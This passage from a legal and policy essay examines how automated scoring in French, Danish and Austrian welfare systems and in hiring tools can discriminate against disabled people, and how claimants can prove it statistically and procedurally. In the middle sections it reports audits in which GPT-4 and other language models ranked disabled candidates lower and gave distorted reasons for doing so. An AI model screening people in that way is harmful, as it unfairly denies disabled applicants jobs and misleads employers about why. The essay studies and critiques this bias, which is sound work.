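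The claimants' better argument is now about effects. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) cites an internal Cnaf study comparing the highest-scoring 5 per cent of households with all recipients. Families receiving the allowance for disabled children are over-represented in the high-scoring group. The brief treats this as discrimination based on economic vulnerability, but it could also support a claim of discrimination by association with a disabled child. The brief does not list AAH recipients among the over-represented groups. However, an average for all AAH recipients could hide the high scores of those with jobs and in-work benefit, because those with guardians score low.

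Cnaf replies that the study is not reliable enough to prove discrimination. It says its limited staff need the score to find overpayments, and that the facts the score uses are indispensable for calculating benefits. La Quadrature du Net answers that needing a fact to pay someone correctly does not entitle an agency to use it to decide whom to investigate. This distinction is fair, but it does not refute Cnaf's defence. If people with irregular earnings are overpaid more often because the forms are difficult, Cnaf has a reason to check those people. It would also have a reason to simplify the forms, which it has started to do.

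The court also has to decide how much harm a check does. Cnaf points out that a quarter of the money its checks correct is owed to recipients. But *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, found that after a paper-based check, staff could send a file to the fraud department without telling the recipient. Being selected for a check is therefore a disadvantage even for someone who has done nothing wrong.

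Random checks would avoid the dispute over targeting. According to minutes published by Cnaf (2025), its ethics committee was warned that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid. Cnaf objects that random checks would find fewer overpayments and fall more heavily on households with no income. It has promised to monitor how often its checks select people who receive disability benefits. Those figures would be more useful than the study if they separated people who work from people who do not.

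By January 2026 ten more organisations had joined the case and the ombudsman had told the court that the score was discriminatory, according to La Quadrature du Net. The written phase was due to close at the end of that month, and the claimants expected a hearing in the spring. They want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the CJEU. A reference could produce an important ruling on data protection or sex discrimination. To rule on disability discrimination, the CJEU would first have to accept that Article 21 of the Charter applies.

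### Denmark's fraud models

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examined Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays Danish pensions, housing benefit and child benefits. The authority uses up to 60 models to flag possible fraud. It uses one, called Really Single, to identify people who claim as single but may have a partner, partly by detecting unusual living arrangements.

Amnesty argued that this puts some disabled people at risk, because a married couple may live apart when one of them needs care in a different home. The model could flag them as suspicious even though they have reported everything correctly. Disabled people and their representatives also told Amnesty that they lived in fear of investigation.

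The authority replied that it had a legal basis for collecting and combining the data. It also rejected Amnesty's view that its system probably amounted to "social scoring", which the EU's AI Act prohibits. It gave Amnesty redacted documents but refused a joint audit and full access to the code and data. Amnesty therefore had no figures showing how often Really Single flagged disabled people, though its account of how the system could harm them was plausible.

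A disabled Dane could not use the Directive to challenge the model, but she could rely on a Danish act of 2018 that bans disability discrimination outside work. She could argue that a search for unusual households puts people who live in care at a particular disadvantage. The authority would say that it has to check who is single because single pensioners receive more money. It would have more difficulty explaining why it could not first exclude couples when its own records already show why they have separate addresses.

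### Austria's score for unemployed people

The Directive does apply to a public body that helps people find work, because it covers access to "all types and to all levels of vocational guidance" and training as well as to jobs. Protecting a disabled person from an employer's selection test would make little sense if a job centre could keep her off the course she needed to pass it.

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to sort unemployed people into three groups by their predicted chances of finding a job. People with more than a 66 per cent chance of working for three months within the next seven would go into the high group. Those with less than a 25 per cent chance of working for six months within two years would go into the low group. Everyone else would go into the middle group. The AMS intended to concentrate expensive training on the middle group and give the low group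 cheaper support.

The AMS's published formula for the short-term forecast deducted 0.67 for a health impairment, which roughly halves the odds in a logistic regression. A person who would otherwise have a 70 per cent chance drops to about 54 per cent and moves from the high group to the middle, where she may be offered more help. A person whose impairment moves her from the middle group to the low one could lose a training place as a result.

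That person would have a good claim of direct discrimination, because the formula deducts points for her impairment. She would have to show that the impairment is a disability under the Directive, since the AMS category may be broader. The service's head, Johannes Kopf, argued that the model merely reflected the disadvantages people already faced in the labour market, but under *Test-Achats* an accurate prediction would not be enough to defeat her claim. The AMS would have a stronger argument if it said that the low group received support designed for its needs, but it would then have to show that this support was at least as good for her as the training she missed.

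No court decided that point. Austria's data protection authority stopped the system in 2020, before it was fully introduced, and the litigation that followed was about data protection. In December 2023 Austria's highest administrative court sent the case back to a lower court to examine how far the score determined what counsellors did.

The Directive would not cover a model that decided how much unemployment benefit the same person received. Under an older directive on sex equality, the CJEU held in *Meyers* (1995) that a British benefit for low-paid working parents concerned access to employment, because it encouraged people to take jobs. The French in-work benefit has much the same purpose. But Directive 2000/78 has a clause excluding state payments, which the older directive lacked, so a disabled worker in France probably could not use *Meyers* to challenge Cnaf's score.

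## Showing statistically that a model discriminates

Amnesty had no figures showing how often Denmark's fraud model flagged disabled people. With such figures, a claimant can compare a protected group's outcomes with everyone else's. This comparison works reasonably well for sex and race but often fails for disability, even when the figures are complete, so claimants also need other kinds of evidence.

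### Ratios and significance tests

The usual method starts with selection rates, the share of each group that passes. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives the impact ratio. Under the "four-fifths rule", US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a test disadvantages a racial, ethnic or sex group. The rule comes from the EEOC's guidelines on validating tests, which do not apply to disability, although an expert witness can use the same calculation in a disability case. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review, and according to the National Law Review the government expected to take final action in November 2026.

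A ratio does not show whether the gap could be luck. For that, statisticians calculate how often a gap at least as large would arise if the tool treated both groups alike. A common test is:

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If z is above 1.96, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5 per cent of the time, and statisticians conventionally call the result significant. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a race case, the Supreme Court referred to "two or three standard deviations", which is roughly the same standard.

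EU law has no four-fifths rule. The Directive's preamble lets member states accept proof of indirect discrimination by any means, including statistics. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a sex discrimination case, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women had worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal. The CJEU said this gap did not appear large enough to indicate indirect discrimination. It also told national courts to check whether the figures covered enough people and whether they reflected chance or a short-term effect.

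### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at an insurance company and 40 of them disclose a disability. The company's automated decision tool advances 8 of the 40 (20 per cent) and 288 of the other 960 (30 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.67, below four-fifths. But z is only about 1.4 because 40 people is a small group, and a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in six. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be about 4.3, and the gap would very rarely arise by chance.

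The first result does not clear the company's tool, though the company might say it does. If the tool really passed 20 per cent of disabled applicants and 30 per cent of others, a test with this many applicants would detect the difference only a little more than a quarter of the time.

Suppose that 5 of the 40 are blind and all 5 fail because their screen readers cannot read the assessment. If they had the same 30 per cent chance of passing as everyone else, all five would still fail 17 per cent of the time (0.7 multiplied by itself five times). That figure would fall below 5 per cent only if there were at least nine blind applicants and all of them failed. Few employers will see nine blind applicants for one job, so statistics of this kind cannot show that the assessment excludes them.

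Averages can also completely hide the exclusion of blind applicants. If 11 of the other 35 disabled applicants had passed, the rate for all 40 would be 27.5 per cent and the ratio 0.92. The company could then truthfully report that its tool met the four-fifths rule for disability, although no blind person could pass.

### Why the figures are so thin

Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, explains that people have different conditions, to different degrees, often more than one at a time, and adapt in different ways, so disability is not a variable with a few values. Splitting the 40 applicants by condition would help find the problem, but it would leave groups of five, two or one.

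Many disabled people also do not disclose their disability. Candidates with speech differences often conceal or downplay them for fear of discrimination, according to *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026). Non-disclosure shrinks the disabled group and places those who did not disclose in the comparison group. Suppose 60 of the 960 applicants in the example are disabled but did not say so, and the tool passes 20 per cent of them too. The true comparison is then 20 out of 100 against 276 out of 900, which gives a z of 2.2. The same decisions would have been significant evidence of discrimination if everyone had disclosed. If the people who disclose are mostly those with more severe impairments, however, the tool may look worse than it is for disabled applicants in general.

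A blind applicant who opens the game, finds that she cannot play it and closes the page may count as having withdrawn. If the employer calculates pass rates only for people who finished the test, those rates will leave her out, and the worse the barrier, the more people they will leave out. A claimant's expert should therefore ask how many people started each stage as well as how many completed it.

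### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known American law that requires statistics about hiring software. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require a ratio for disability or set a minimum ratio.

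An employer can therefore comply fully even if no blind person can use its tool. Adding disability to the list would change little, because the city's rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and the five blind applicants above make up only 0.5 per cent.

The law probably also influences what suppliers test voluntarily. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) had already noted that makers who worked on the fairness of their hiring systems often considered only sex, ethnicity and age, and ignored disability. A supplier whose tool does well in a New York audit may sincerely call it fair without having checked how it treats disabled people.

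### Paired CVs and the GPT-4 experiment

Researchers can overcome the shortage of applicants by sending out pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the characteristic they want to study. A difference in the response is then hard to attribute to anything else. Fabris and colleagues note that direct discrimination can be proved with this control and is difficult to prove without it. Trewin cites a field experiment on human employers in which cover letters that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26 per cent fewer positive responses than letters that did not.

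In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a language model. They started with the real CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and a real advertisement for a student research job at a large software company. They then made six enhanced versions of the CV, each with four added items: a leadership award, a scholarship, a seat on a panel and membership of a student organisation. Each item named a disability. The deaf version, for example, listed a scholarship for deaf students. The four items took up less than 7 per cent of the CV.

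They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to rank each enhanced CV against the original ten times. Because the enhanced CV had everything in the original and more, a fair ranking should have put it first. They repeated the experiment with a customised GPT-4 that they had instructed to avoid ableism and respect disability justice.

| Disability named on the CV | Times ranked first out of 10, GPT-4 | Times ranked first out of 10, customised version |
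|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 | 10 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

Even if the additions had been worth nothing, GPT-4 should have ranked the autism CV first about half the time, so the chance of ten losses in a row would have been about one in a thousand. Its written explanations also suggest discrimination. GPT-4 criticised the enhanced CVs for a narrow research focus, although the research was identical, and it credited the autism version with less leadership experience despite the extra leadership award. The researchers also checked that extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower a CV's rank.

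The experiment has limits, which the researchers acknowledge. It used one person's CV, one job and ten trials per condition. Ten rankings of the same pair show how consistently the model treats that pair, but they are little evidence of how it would treat ten different people. GPT-4 is also a little erratic. When Glazko and colleagues gave it two identical CVs, it called them equal only seven times out of ten. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results are evidence about a past model, though the study is still a useful template for testing current ones.

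### What later audits found

Most people do not put a disability on their CV, but many American application forms have asked about it separately. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tests how the answer affects a model's choice of candidate. Five models were given sets of three candidates with the same name, sex, race and qualifications. One candidate reported a disability, one reported none and one declined to answer. Across 16 occupations and about 102,000 samples, every model picked the candidate who reported no disability most often. GPT-4o-mini picked candidates who declined to answer less often than those who disclosed a disability, while two other models picked them more often. Mistral-7B generated the explanation that a man without a disability had "built a career without needing accommodations".

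All five models were small, and none is current. The design also exaggerates the practical effect. When candidates are otherwise identical, a slight preference could decide nearly every case, but it could decide hardly any in a real pool, where candidates differ in other ways.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, dealt with this by varying the qualifications as well. They generated 100 candidates for each of 177 American occupations and made eight versions of every CV, covering each combination of male or female, black or white, and disabled or not. Each of 29 models chose one candidate from each of 70,800 pairs of different candidates. The researchers used a regression to separate the weight a model gave to disability from the weight it gave to education, experience and skills.

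Among 20 models trained to follow instructions, disabled candidates had about 6 per cent lower odds of being chosen than equally qualified candidates without disabilities. In a contest between two such candidates, the disabled one would win about 48 times in 100. The penalty varied widely between models, and some favoured disabled candidates. On average, the same models favoured women and black candidates. Ten comparisons of a model before and after this training, known as alignment, suggested that it had more than doubled the disability penalty. In the one family of models whose training data are fully open, the safety examples contained less about the fair treatment of disabled people than about sex or race.

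An auditor following New York's rules could therefore find acceptable ratios for sex and race in a tool built on such a model and miss the group that the model disadvantages. Wang and colleagues make a related criticism of the New York law and the AI Act, which they describe as focused on aggregate discrimination.

They also compare the models with human employers, who gave disabled applicants 41 per cent fewer positive responses in earlier experiments. The comparison is rough, because the human employers decided whether to reply to an applicant at all, whereas each model had to choose between two applicants. Employers will still want to cite it as evidence that software is fairer than their recruiters, which may well be true. The CVs shown to the models said only that the candidate "reports a disability", and Glazko's results for autism and blindness were so different that an average for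 disability in general may not show much about how a model treats autistic applicants. The newest models that Wang and colleagues tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced.

*ABLEIST* (2025) studied another kind of harm, which arises in what models write about candidates. It examined 2,820 hiring scenarios from six models and combined disability with gender, nationality and caste. Its results matter most where a recruiter reads the model's summary of a candidate without a score.

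### From a published audit to an employer's tool

None of these studies tested the product that rejected a particular claimant. A commercial tool may use a different model or prompt, or remove awards before scoring. If an employer pasted CVs into GPT-4 in early 2024 with a prompt like the one in Glazko's study, that study would be strong evidence against the employer. For most other employers, it shows enough of a problem to justify testing their own tools. Kamruzzaman and Kim's result matters only if the employer let the model see answers to the disability question, and a well-run company would keep those answers from anyone or anything that selects applicants.

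Small effects are also hard to prove. A 6 per cent penalty gives a ratio of about 0.94, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If an employer's tool passed 30 per cent of applicants generally and 28.2 per cent of disabled ones, and 4 per cent of applicants disclosed a disability, the gap would not be statistically significant until roughly 65,000 people had applied. Wang and colleagues could detect a penalty this small because they had more than a million choices to study. An expert could do the same by running thousands of paired CVs through the employer's tool, but the claimant would first have to get access to it from the defendant.

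A court may still ask whether such a small gap matters. It would matter to someone who missed the cut-off by one point, but the claimant would have to show that this happened to her.

### Error rates and transcripts

When software must recognise an input before scoring it, a claimant can measure how often the recognition is wrong. The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number the speaker said. Suppose the accounts analyst gives a 200-word answer in his video interview and the system makes 70 errors, a rate of 35 per cent, when its usual rate is 6 per cent. That one recording is enough to show that the system does not transcribe his speech accurately.

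The applicant still has to show that the transcription errors affected his score. His expert could type out what he actually said and give the correct transcript to the same scoring model. If the score rises from 52 to 74 and the cut-off was 65, the expert has shown that the errors put him below the cut-off, which a comparison of groups could not show. The employer might reply that a recruiter watched the video and disliked the answer, in which case the transcript no longer matters.

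In the EU he would usually also need evidence about others with the same disability. They need not be rejected applicants, because the Directive covers practices that "would put" people at a disadvantage. Ten volunteers whose speech is slurred after a stroke could record answers, and the expert could score each answer using both the machine's transcript and a correct one. If the correct transcript scored higher for all ten, the probability of that happening by chance would be about one in a thousand.

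The same approach helps the blind applicants. Five people failing one test proved little, because that would happen by chance 17 per cent of the time. But if five blind people take both the original assessment and an accessible version of equal difficulty, all five would do better on the accessible one by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. Each person is compared with herself, so differences between people matter less. The expert should vary which version comes first, because practice also raises scores. If a screen reader cannot read the test at all, a court should not need this comparison, because a short video of the screen reader announcing nothing would be enough.

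### Looking inside the model

An expert can also examine the model's features, which are the facts it uses. Trewin advises developers to ask which of their variables a disability might affect, and gives the time someone takes to finish a task as a common example. In 2022 the EEOC suggested that employers ask suppliers whether any trait a tool measures correlates with particular disabilities. If a simple model deducts points for every month out of work, the expert can read the size of the deduction directly from the model.

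Some features look harmless even to a careful reader. Brookings' *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default* describes a hypothetical model trained on videos of successful salespeople that learns to reward leaning forward with one arm on the table. If none of those salespeople had a disability that affected their posture, the training data contain no sign of a problem. An expert would find it only by thinking about who cannot sit like that. Finding such problems is harder still when one company's program reads the CV and another's ranks it, because the first program's errors become inputs to the second. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) is about this difficulty.

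A tool's features show how it could exclude someone, but a claimant must still connect them to her own rejection. The most direct way is for an expert to change the one fact in her application that reflects her disability and run it through the tool again. Such a test could show, for example, that the analyst who scored 66 with his fourteen-month gap would have scored 78 without it.

Removing the gap is complicated because something has to replace it. If the expert fills the fourteen months with work, the analyst also gains experience. If she moves his earlier jobs forward to close the gap, his career starts later. She should try both and check whether the result is the same. She also needs the version of the model that rejected him, since suppliers update their products. If the tool gives different answers to the same CV, as GPT-4 did, she has to run each version of the CV many times and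 compare the averages.

This kind of test suits disability well because it requires no information about other applicants and the size of the group does not matter. In a claim under the ADA's ban on screening out "an individual", the claimant may need no other statistical evidence.

### Do fairness metrics work for disability?

Computer scientists have developed many formal measures of fairness. The impact ratio corresponds closely to one of the simplest, "statistical parity", under which a tool should select the same proportion of each group. Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* that disability needs an approach "fundamentally different" from the one used for other protected characteristics.

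Their main reason is that the usual methods treat a protected group as homogeneous. One disabled candidate needs more time for a test, another avoids eye contact in an interview and a third has a gap in his CV after a long illness. No single correction to the scores would help all three. They propose modelling the limitations a disability may cause instead of group membership. The developer would ask which limitations to consider, how much each one matters for the assessment and how to accommodate it. They admit that such a model could be too vague to be useful or too rigid to allow for individual differences.

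In Trewin's example, 50 of 1,000 applicants are disabled, and the employer will interview 20. Statistical parity requires one disabled interviewee. If an inaccessible test excludes the five applicants who use screen readers or magnifiers, the employer can still achieve parity by interviewing one of the other 45 disabled applicants.

Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, takes the criticism further and questions what the metrics count. He draws on philosophers such as Amartya Sen, who argued that equal resources do not make people equally well off if some need more than others to do the same things. Lundgard thinks fairness metrics have the same fault because they mostly measure how a system distributes something resembling a resource. Giving every applicant twelve minutes for a test is equal in that sense but can still be unfair, which is why the law on accommodation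 exists. But a metric could count something better than resources, so his argument is stronger against the metrics in common use than against measuring fairness at all.

Others have found ways to keep some of the usual methods. Kassir and colleagues (2023), whose study Glazko and colleagues summarise, examined a hiring assessment that its developers had adjusted to reduce disparities between groups. The data covered 400,000 people, including some who had used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers compared the results of people who had used these accommodations with those of other candidates and found that the adjustments worked. With enough data, then, group statistics can be informative about particular conditions. However, the study covers only three fairly common conditions, and it does not cover people who never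 asked for an accommodation, such as someone with dyslexia who did not know she could.

*How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* describes methods that use information about disability when developers build a model but not when it scores applicants. Trewin suggests "individual fairness", which requires a tool to treat similar people similarly. An auditor can check this without knowing who is disabled. But she must decide what makes two people similar, and if she includes the time each person took, she builds the disadvantage into the definition.

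Buyl and colleagues are right that a good ratio does not prove a tool is free of discrimination, because it may hide the exclusion of a small group. A bad ratio is still informative. If a supplier pools results from fifty employers and finds that disabled applicants pass far less often, it has good reason to investigate, whatever mix of conditions those applicants have. Buyl and colleagues also recommend auditing systems for patterns of bias. A sensible court would give a bad ratio real weight as evidence for the claimant, and a good ratio much less weight as evidence for the employer.

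### Testing without asking about disability

To calculate any ratio, somebody has to know who is disabled, and both legal systems restrict that knowledge to protect disabled people.

Federal contractors used to be the main exception in the United States. Rules under Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act required them to invite applicants and staff to disclose on a standard form whether they had a disability, and to compare the share of disabled people in their workforce with a goal of 7 per cent. Goldstein (2026), in *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability*, reports that the Labor Department office responsible for contractors abolished the form, effective 21 September 2026. The office read the ADA as barring employers from asking applicants about disability "without exception". The EEOC had read the statute less strictly in 1995, when it accepted voluntary questions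 for affirmative action.

The new rule also ends the goal and the analysis that went with it, according to Duane Morris' *OFCCP Finalizes Three Rules Resetting Federal Contractor Affirmative Action Requirements* (2026). Seyfarth advises contractors to stop collecting the data unless they have a separate purpose that complies with the ADA. Testing software for bias might be such a purpose, but few employers will ask applicants about disability for that reason, because they would be taking a legal risk to produce evidence that could be used against them. Disclosures like those of the 40 applicants in the example above may therefore become rare.

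The rule has some merit, because a company that never asks about disability cannot leak the answer to a model, and Kamruzzaman and Kim's experiment shows what can happen if a model receives it. American employers can still test a tool with invented CVs, which need no personal data, or pay disabled people to try it as testers rather than as applicants. They can also study requests for accommodation, as Kassir and colleagues did, if they follow the ADA's confidentiality rules.

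In the EU, an employer that wants this information needs an exception to the GDPR's restrictions on health data. Buyl and colleagues point to two, one for duties under employment law and one for substantial public interest. An employer could argue that it must test its tool to meet its duty not to discriminate. But both exceptions need a basis in EU or national law, so their availability may differ between, for example, Germany and Ireland.

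Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for this problem. It allows the provider of a high-risk system, a category that generally includes hiring software, to "exceptionally" process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The provider may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

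Synthetic data could make the exception hard to use for CV screeners, since a supplier can easily invent CVs. The exception is more useful for speech and video, where a supplier can hardly imitate the full range of disabled people's voices and movements and needs recordings of real people. But the exception only lets a supplier use the data, without obliging anyone to provide them, and applicants who fear discrimination have little reason to trust the company that scores them.

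The exception in its 2024 form also covers providers but not the employers that use their systems. An employer that wants to check how a purchased tool treats its own applicants must rely on the GDPR instead. The provider must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias, so a claimant who sues two years later may find that the provider measured what she needs to prove but no longer has the underlying data.

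## Getting at the evidence and shifting the burden of proof

The accounts analyst needs access to the model that rejected him to rerun his CV without the fourteen-month gap. The supplier has the model, the employer has his score, and he has only a rejection email. American law can eventually force both companies to hand over evidence, but only after he has filed and pleaded his case. EU law gives him weaker access to documents, but it may require the employer to prove that it did not discriminate.

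### Filing the charge

In the United States, the analyst has 180 or 300 days to file an EEOC charge. Under *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), this period generally runs from the day the employer communicates its decision, so it starts with the rejection email even if he learns a year later that software read his CV. Courts can extend the deadline for someone who could not reasonably have known, but seldom do.

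He can file the charge without evidence about the model, but he should draft it broadly. Courts usually limit a later lawsuit to the companies named in the charge and to complaints that were in it or would naturally follow from it. If he mentions only a refusal of extra time, he may lose the chance to sue over the employment gap.

Filing a charge also protects evidence. EEOC regulations require private employers to keep application records for only one year, but once someone files a charge, they must keep everything relevant until the case ends. The rule covers records that an employer has "made or kept", so a supplier could argue that its own logs are not covered. His lawyer should write to both companies immediately and ask them to preserve his score, the settings and the version of the model.

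### Pleading a case without data

A federal complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. In *Swierkiewicz v. Sorema* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination complaint need not set out a prima facie case, because the claimant may not have the evidence yet. Judges still expect some explanation of how the tool could have harmed the particular claimant, and Jill Hughes's claim against Workday failed at first because it gave none.

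The analyst could say that he met every requirement in the advertisement, that the rejection came overnight, that his gap was medical and that the supplier promises in its brochure to reward "career continuity". An allegation that AI is biased against disabled people would not be enough.

### Discovery and trade secrets

If the court does not dismiss the complaint, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers anything relevant, proportionate to the case and not privileged. The applicant can ask the employer for everyone's scores at that stage, the history of the cut-off and any study validating the tool. He can also ask the recruiter whether she opened his file. If he has not sued the supplier, he can subpoena it.

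The supplier will probably object that its model is a trade secret. American law has no absolute privilege for trade secrets, and a judge can limit disclosure to the claimant's lawyers and experts. A narrow request weakens the objection further. For example, an expert could submit fifty versions of the analyst's CV on the supplier's own computers and get the scores without seeing any code.

The same approach also keeps costs down, because it requires rescoring only one CV. A judge might well refuse to make a supplier copy ten million old CVs for a claim worth $15,000 in back pay.

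The model that made the decision may no longer exist. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence for a lawsuit, a judge can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. The judge can tell a jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company only if the company intended to deprive the other side of it. A supplier that carelessly overwrote last year's model will probably avoid that presumption.

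### Who has to prove what

| Claim | What the applicant shows | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | A prima facie case and, in the end, discrimination itself | State a legitimate reason |
| Screening out (US) | The criterion excludes him, or tends to, because of his disability | Prove business necessity, including that no accommodation would work |
| Refused accommodation (US) | A change that seems reasonable on its face | Prove undue hardship |
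| Direct or indirect discrimination (EU) | Facts from which a court may presume it | Prove that there was none, or justify the criterion |

The difference matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. In an American disparate treatment case, the analyst then loses, because the employer only has to state a reason. In the EU, the employer loses if the analyst has raised the presumption of discrimination.

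In the United States, "the software gave him 66" may not count as a reason. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court required the employer's explanation to be clear and specific enough for the claimant to challenge it. The claimant could argue that an unexplained number fails this test. He has little need for that argument in a screening-out case, because an employer that cannot say what its model measures will struggle to prove that the measurement is job-related.

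### Danfoss and the opaque pay system

Article 10 of the Directive contains the rule on shifting the burden of proof. The rule does not apply to criminal cases, and member states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts. National courts decide which facts are enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, with guidance from the CJEU.

That guidance began with a case about women's pay. According to the Czech government's summary, Úřad vlády ČR's *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, a Danish union sued on behalf of two female employees of Danfoss. The company added individual supplements to basic pay for mobility, training and seniority, and a woman could not find out why a man doing the same work earned more. The union could show only that men in the two women's pay groups earned more on average than women.

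The CJEU held in 1989 that when a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Requiring more evidence from her would have left her without effective protection.

Danfoss could still defend its criteria, but not with a vague label. If "mobility" meant the quality of someone's work and systematically produced lower pay for women, the company could not justify it, because women's work is not generally worse. If it meant willingness to work varying hours and in varying places, the company could justify it by showing that this mattered for the specific job. A hiring model's score for "potential" raises the same question of what the word means.

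### No right to the file, but silence can count

Patrick Kelly, a teacher in Dublin, applied for a master's degree in social work and was rejected. He believed that he was better qualified than the least-qualified woman offered a place, and asked the university for the other candidates' applications and scoring sheets. The university offered him part of the information. In *Patrick Kelly v National University of Ireland* (2011), the CJEU held that the rule on the burden of proof gave him no right to the documents. It added that a refusal to disclose could undermine the purpose of the law, and left the Irish court to decide whether this refusal did.

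Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer, twice applied to a German company looking for an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. She sued for sex, age and ethnic discrimination and asked for the successful candidate's file, but received no information. The CJEU's *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) confirmed that EU law does not entitle a rejected applicant even to know whether the employer hired someone else. But a refusal to grant *any* access to information can be one of the factors that raise a presumption of discrimination. Another could be that the company did not dispute her qualifications but still did not interview her.

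*Meister* interpreted the Directive itself, so the analyst can rely on it directly, but it may not help him much. Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim in 2013, after the CJEU had ruled. An employer can also avoid complete silence by sending a few general paragraphs about its "fair and consistent AI", and a national court would then have to decide whether that counts as an answer.

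### When the employer announces its policy

A claimant sometimes needs no internal documents. Feryn was a Belgian company that sold and installed garage-type doors. According to the CJEU's *Case C-54/07* (2008), its director said publicly that the firm was looking for fitters but could not employ "immigrants". Belgium's equality body sued without naming anyone Feryn had turned away.

The CJEU held that an employer's public statements that it will not recruit people of foreign origin are enough for a presumption of direct discrimination. The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that its actual hiring did not match the statements, as Crowell & Moring's *Public statements on non-recruitment of candidate employees of a foreign origin* explains. According to the website Law and Pluralism, the court also held that EU law permits equality bodies to sue without an identifiable victim, but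 only where national law provides for it.

Few companies will announce that their software rejects disabled people, but they do publish descriptions of what it selects for. If a careers page included the statement "our AI looks for uninterrupted careers", an analyst would know which criterion to challenge as indirect discrimination, and identifying that criterion is often the hardest part. The statement would not raise a presumption of direct discrimination, because career gaps have many causes.

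### Should an unexplained model be enough?

A model that nobody can explain resembles the opaque pay system in *Danfoss*. Claimants cannot realistically get access to the training data or the model's logic. Mezei and Träger call this an "enforcement choke point" in *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*. A court could presume discrimination whenever an employer rejects a disabled applicant using a model that the employer cannot or will not explain.

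Kelly-Lyth argues, more modestly, that a claimant can succeed without knowing how a model works if she shows that it disadvantages people with her characteristic. An employer that cannot explain the model may then be unable to justify it. Kelly-Lyth also cites Gerards and Xenidis, who suggest that national courts could count a refusal to disclose information about an algorithm towards a prima facie case.

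The main objection to the wider presumption is that *Danfoss* depended on both an opaque pay system and a pay gap. Workers can compare payslips, but rejected applicants seldom know one another, and disabled applicants are usually too few for a reliable average. Without a gap or a substitute for it, nothing connects a hiring model's opacity to disability. The applicant could equally claim that the model rejected him for his age or religion, and the employer would have to disprove every ground.

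Employers can also argue that human judgement is opaque. Meister's rejections came with no explanation, and the CJEU treated that silence as only one factor. A stricter rule for software might push employers back towards interviews that leave no record. But employers have less excuse for not explaining a model's decision, because they can rerun the model, which they can't do with a recruiter.

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 already makes an employer disprove pay discrimination if it has ignored its transparency duties, but no equivalent exists for disabled applicants. The Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems.

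These objections defeat a presumption based on opacity alone, but not one based on opacity and a fact that points to disability. The fact need not be a statistic, because the CJEU reasoned in *HK Danmark* from how a criterion works. The Bologna labour tribunal reasoned similarly about software in 2020, in a case Carter describes. Unions had sued the delivery company Deliveroo over a system that ranked riders by participation and reliability. The tribunal found that because the system ignored riders' reasons for not working or for cancelling, it was likely to put protected groups at a particular disadvantage.

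The analyst could therefore show that he met the advertised requirements, that he has a medical gap in his CV and that the employer refuses to say whether the gap mattered. That should be enough for a court to require an answer from the employer. The burden would be light, since the employer could rescore the CV without the gap and report the result. If the score barely changed, the presumption of discrimination would largely disappear.

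### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

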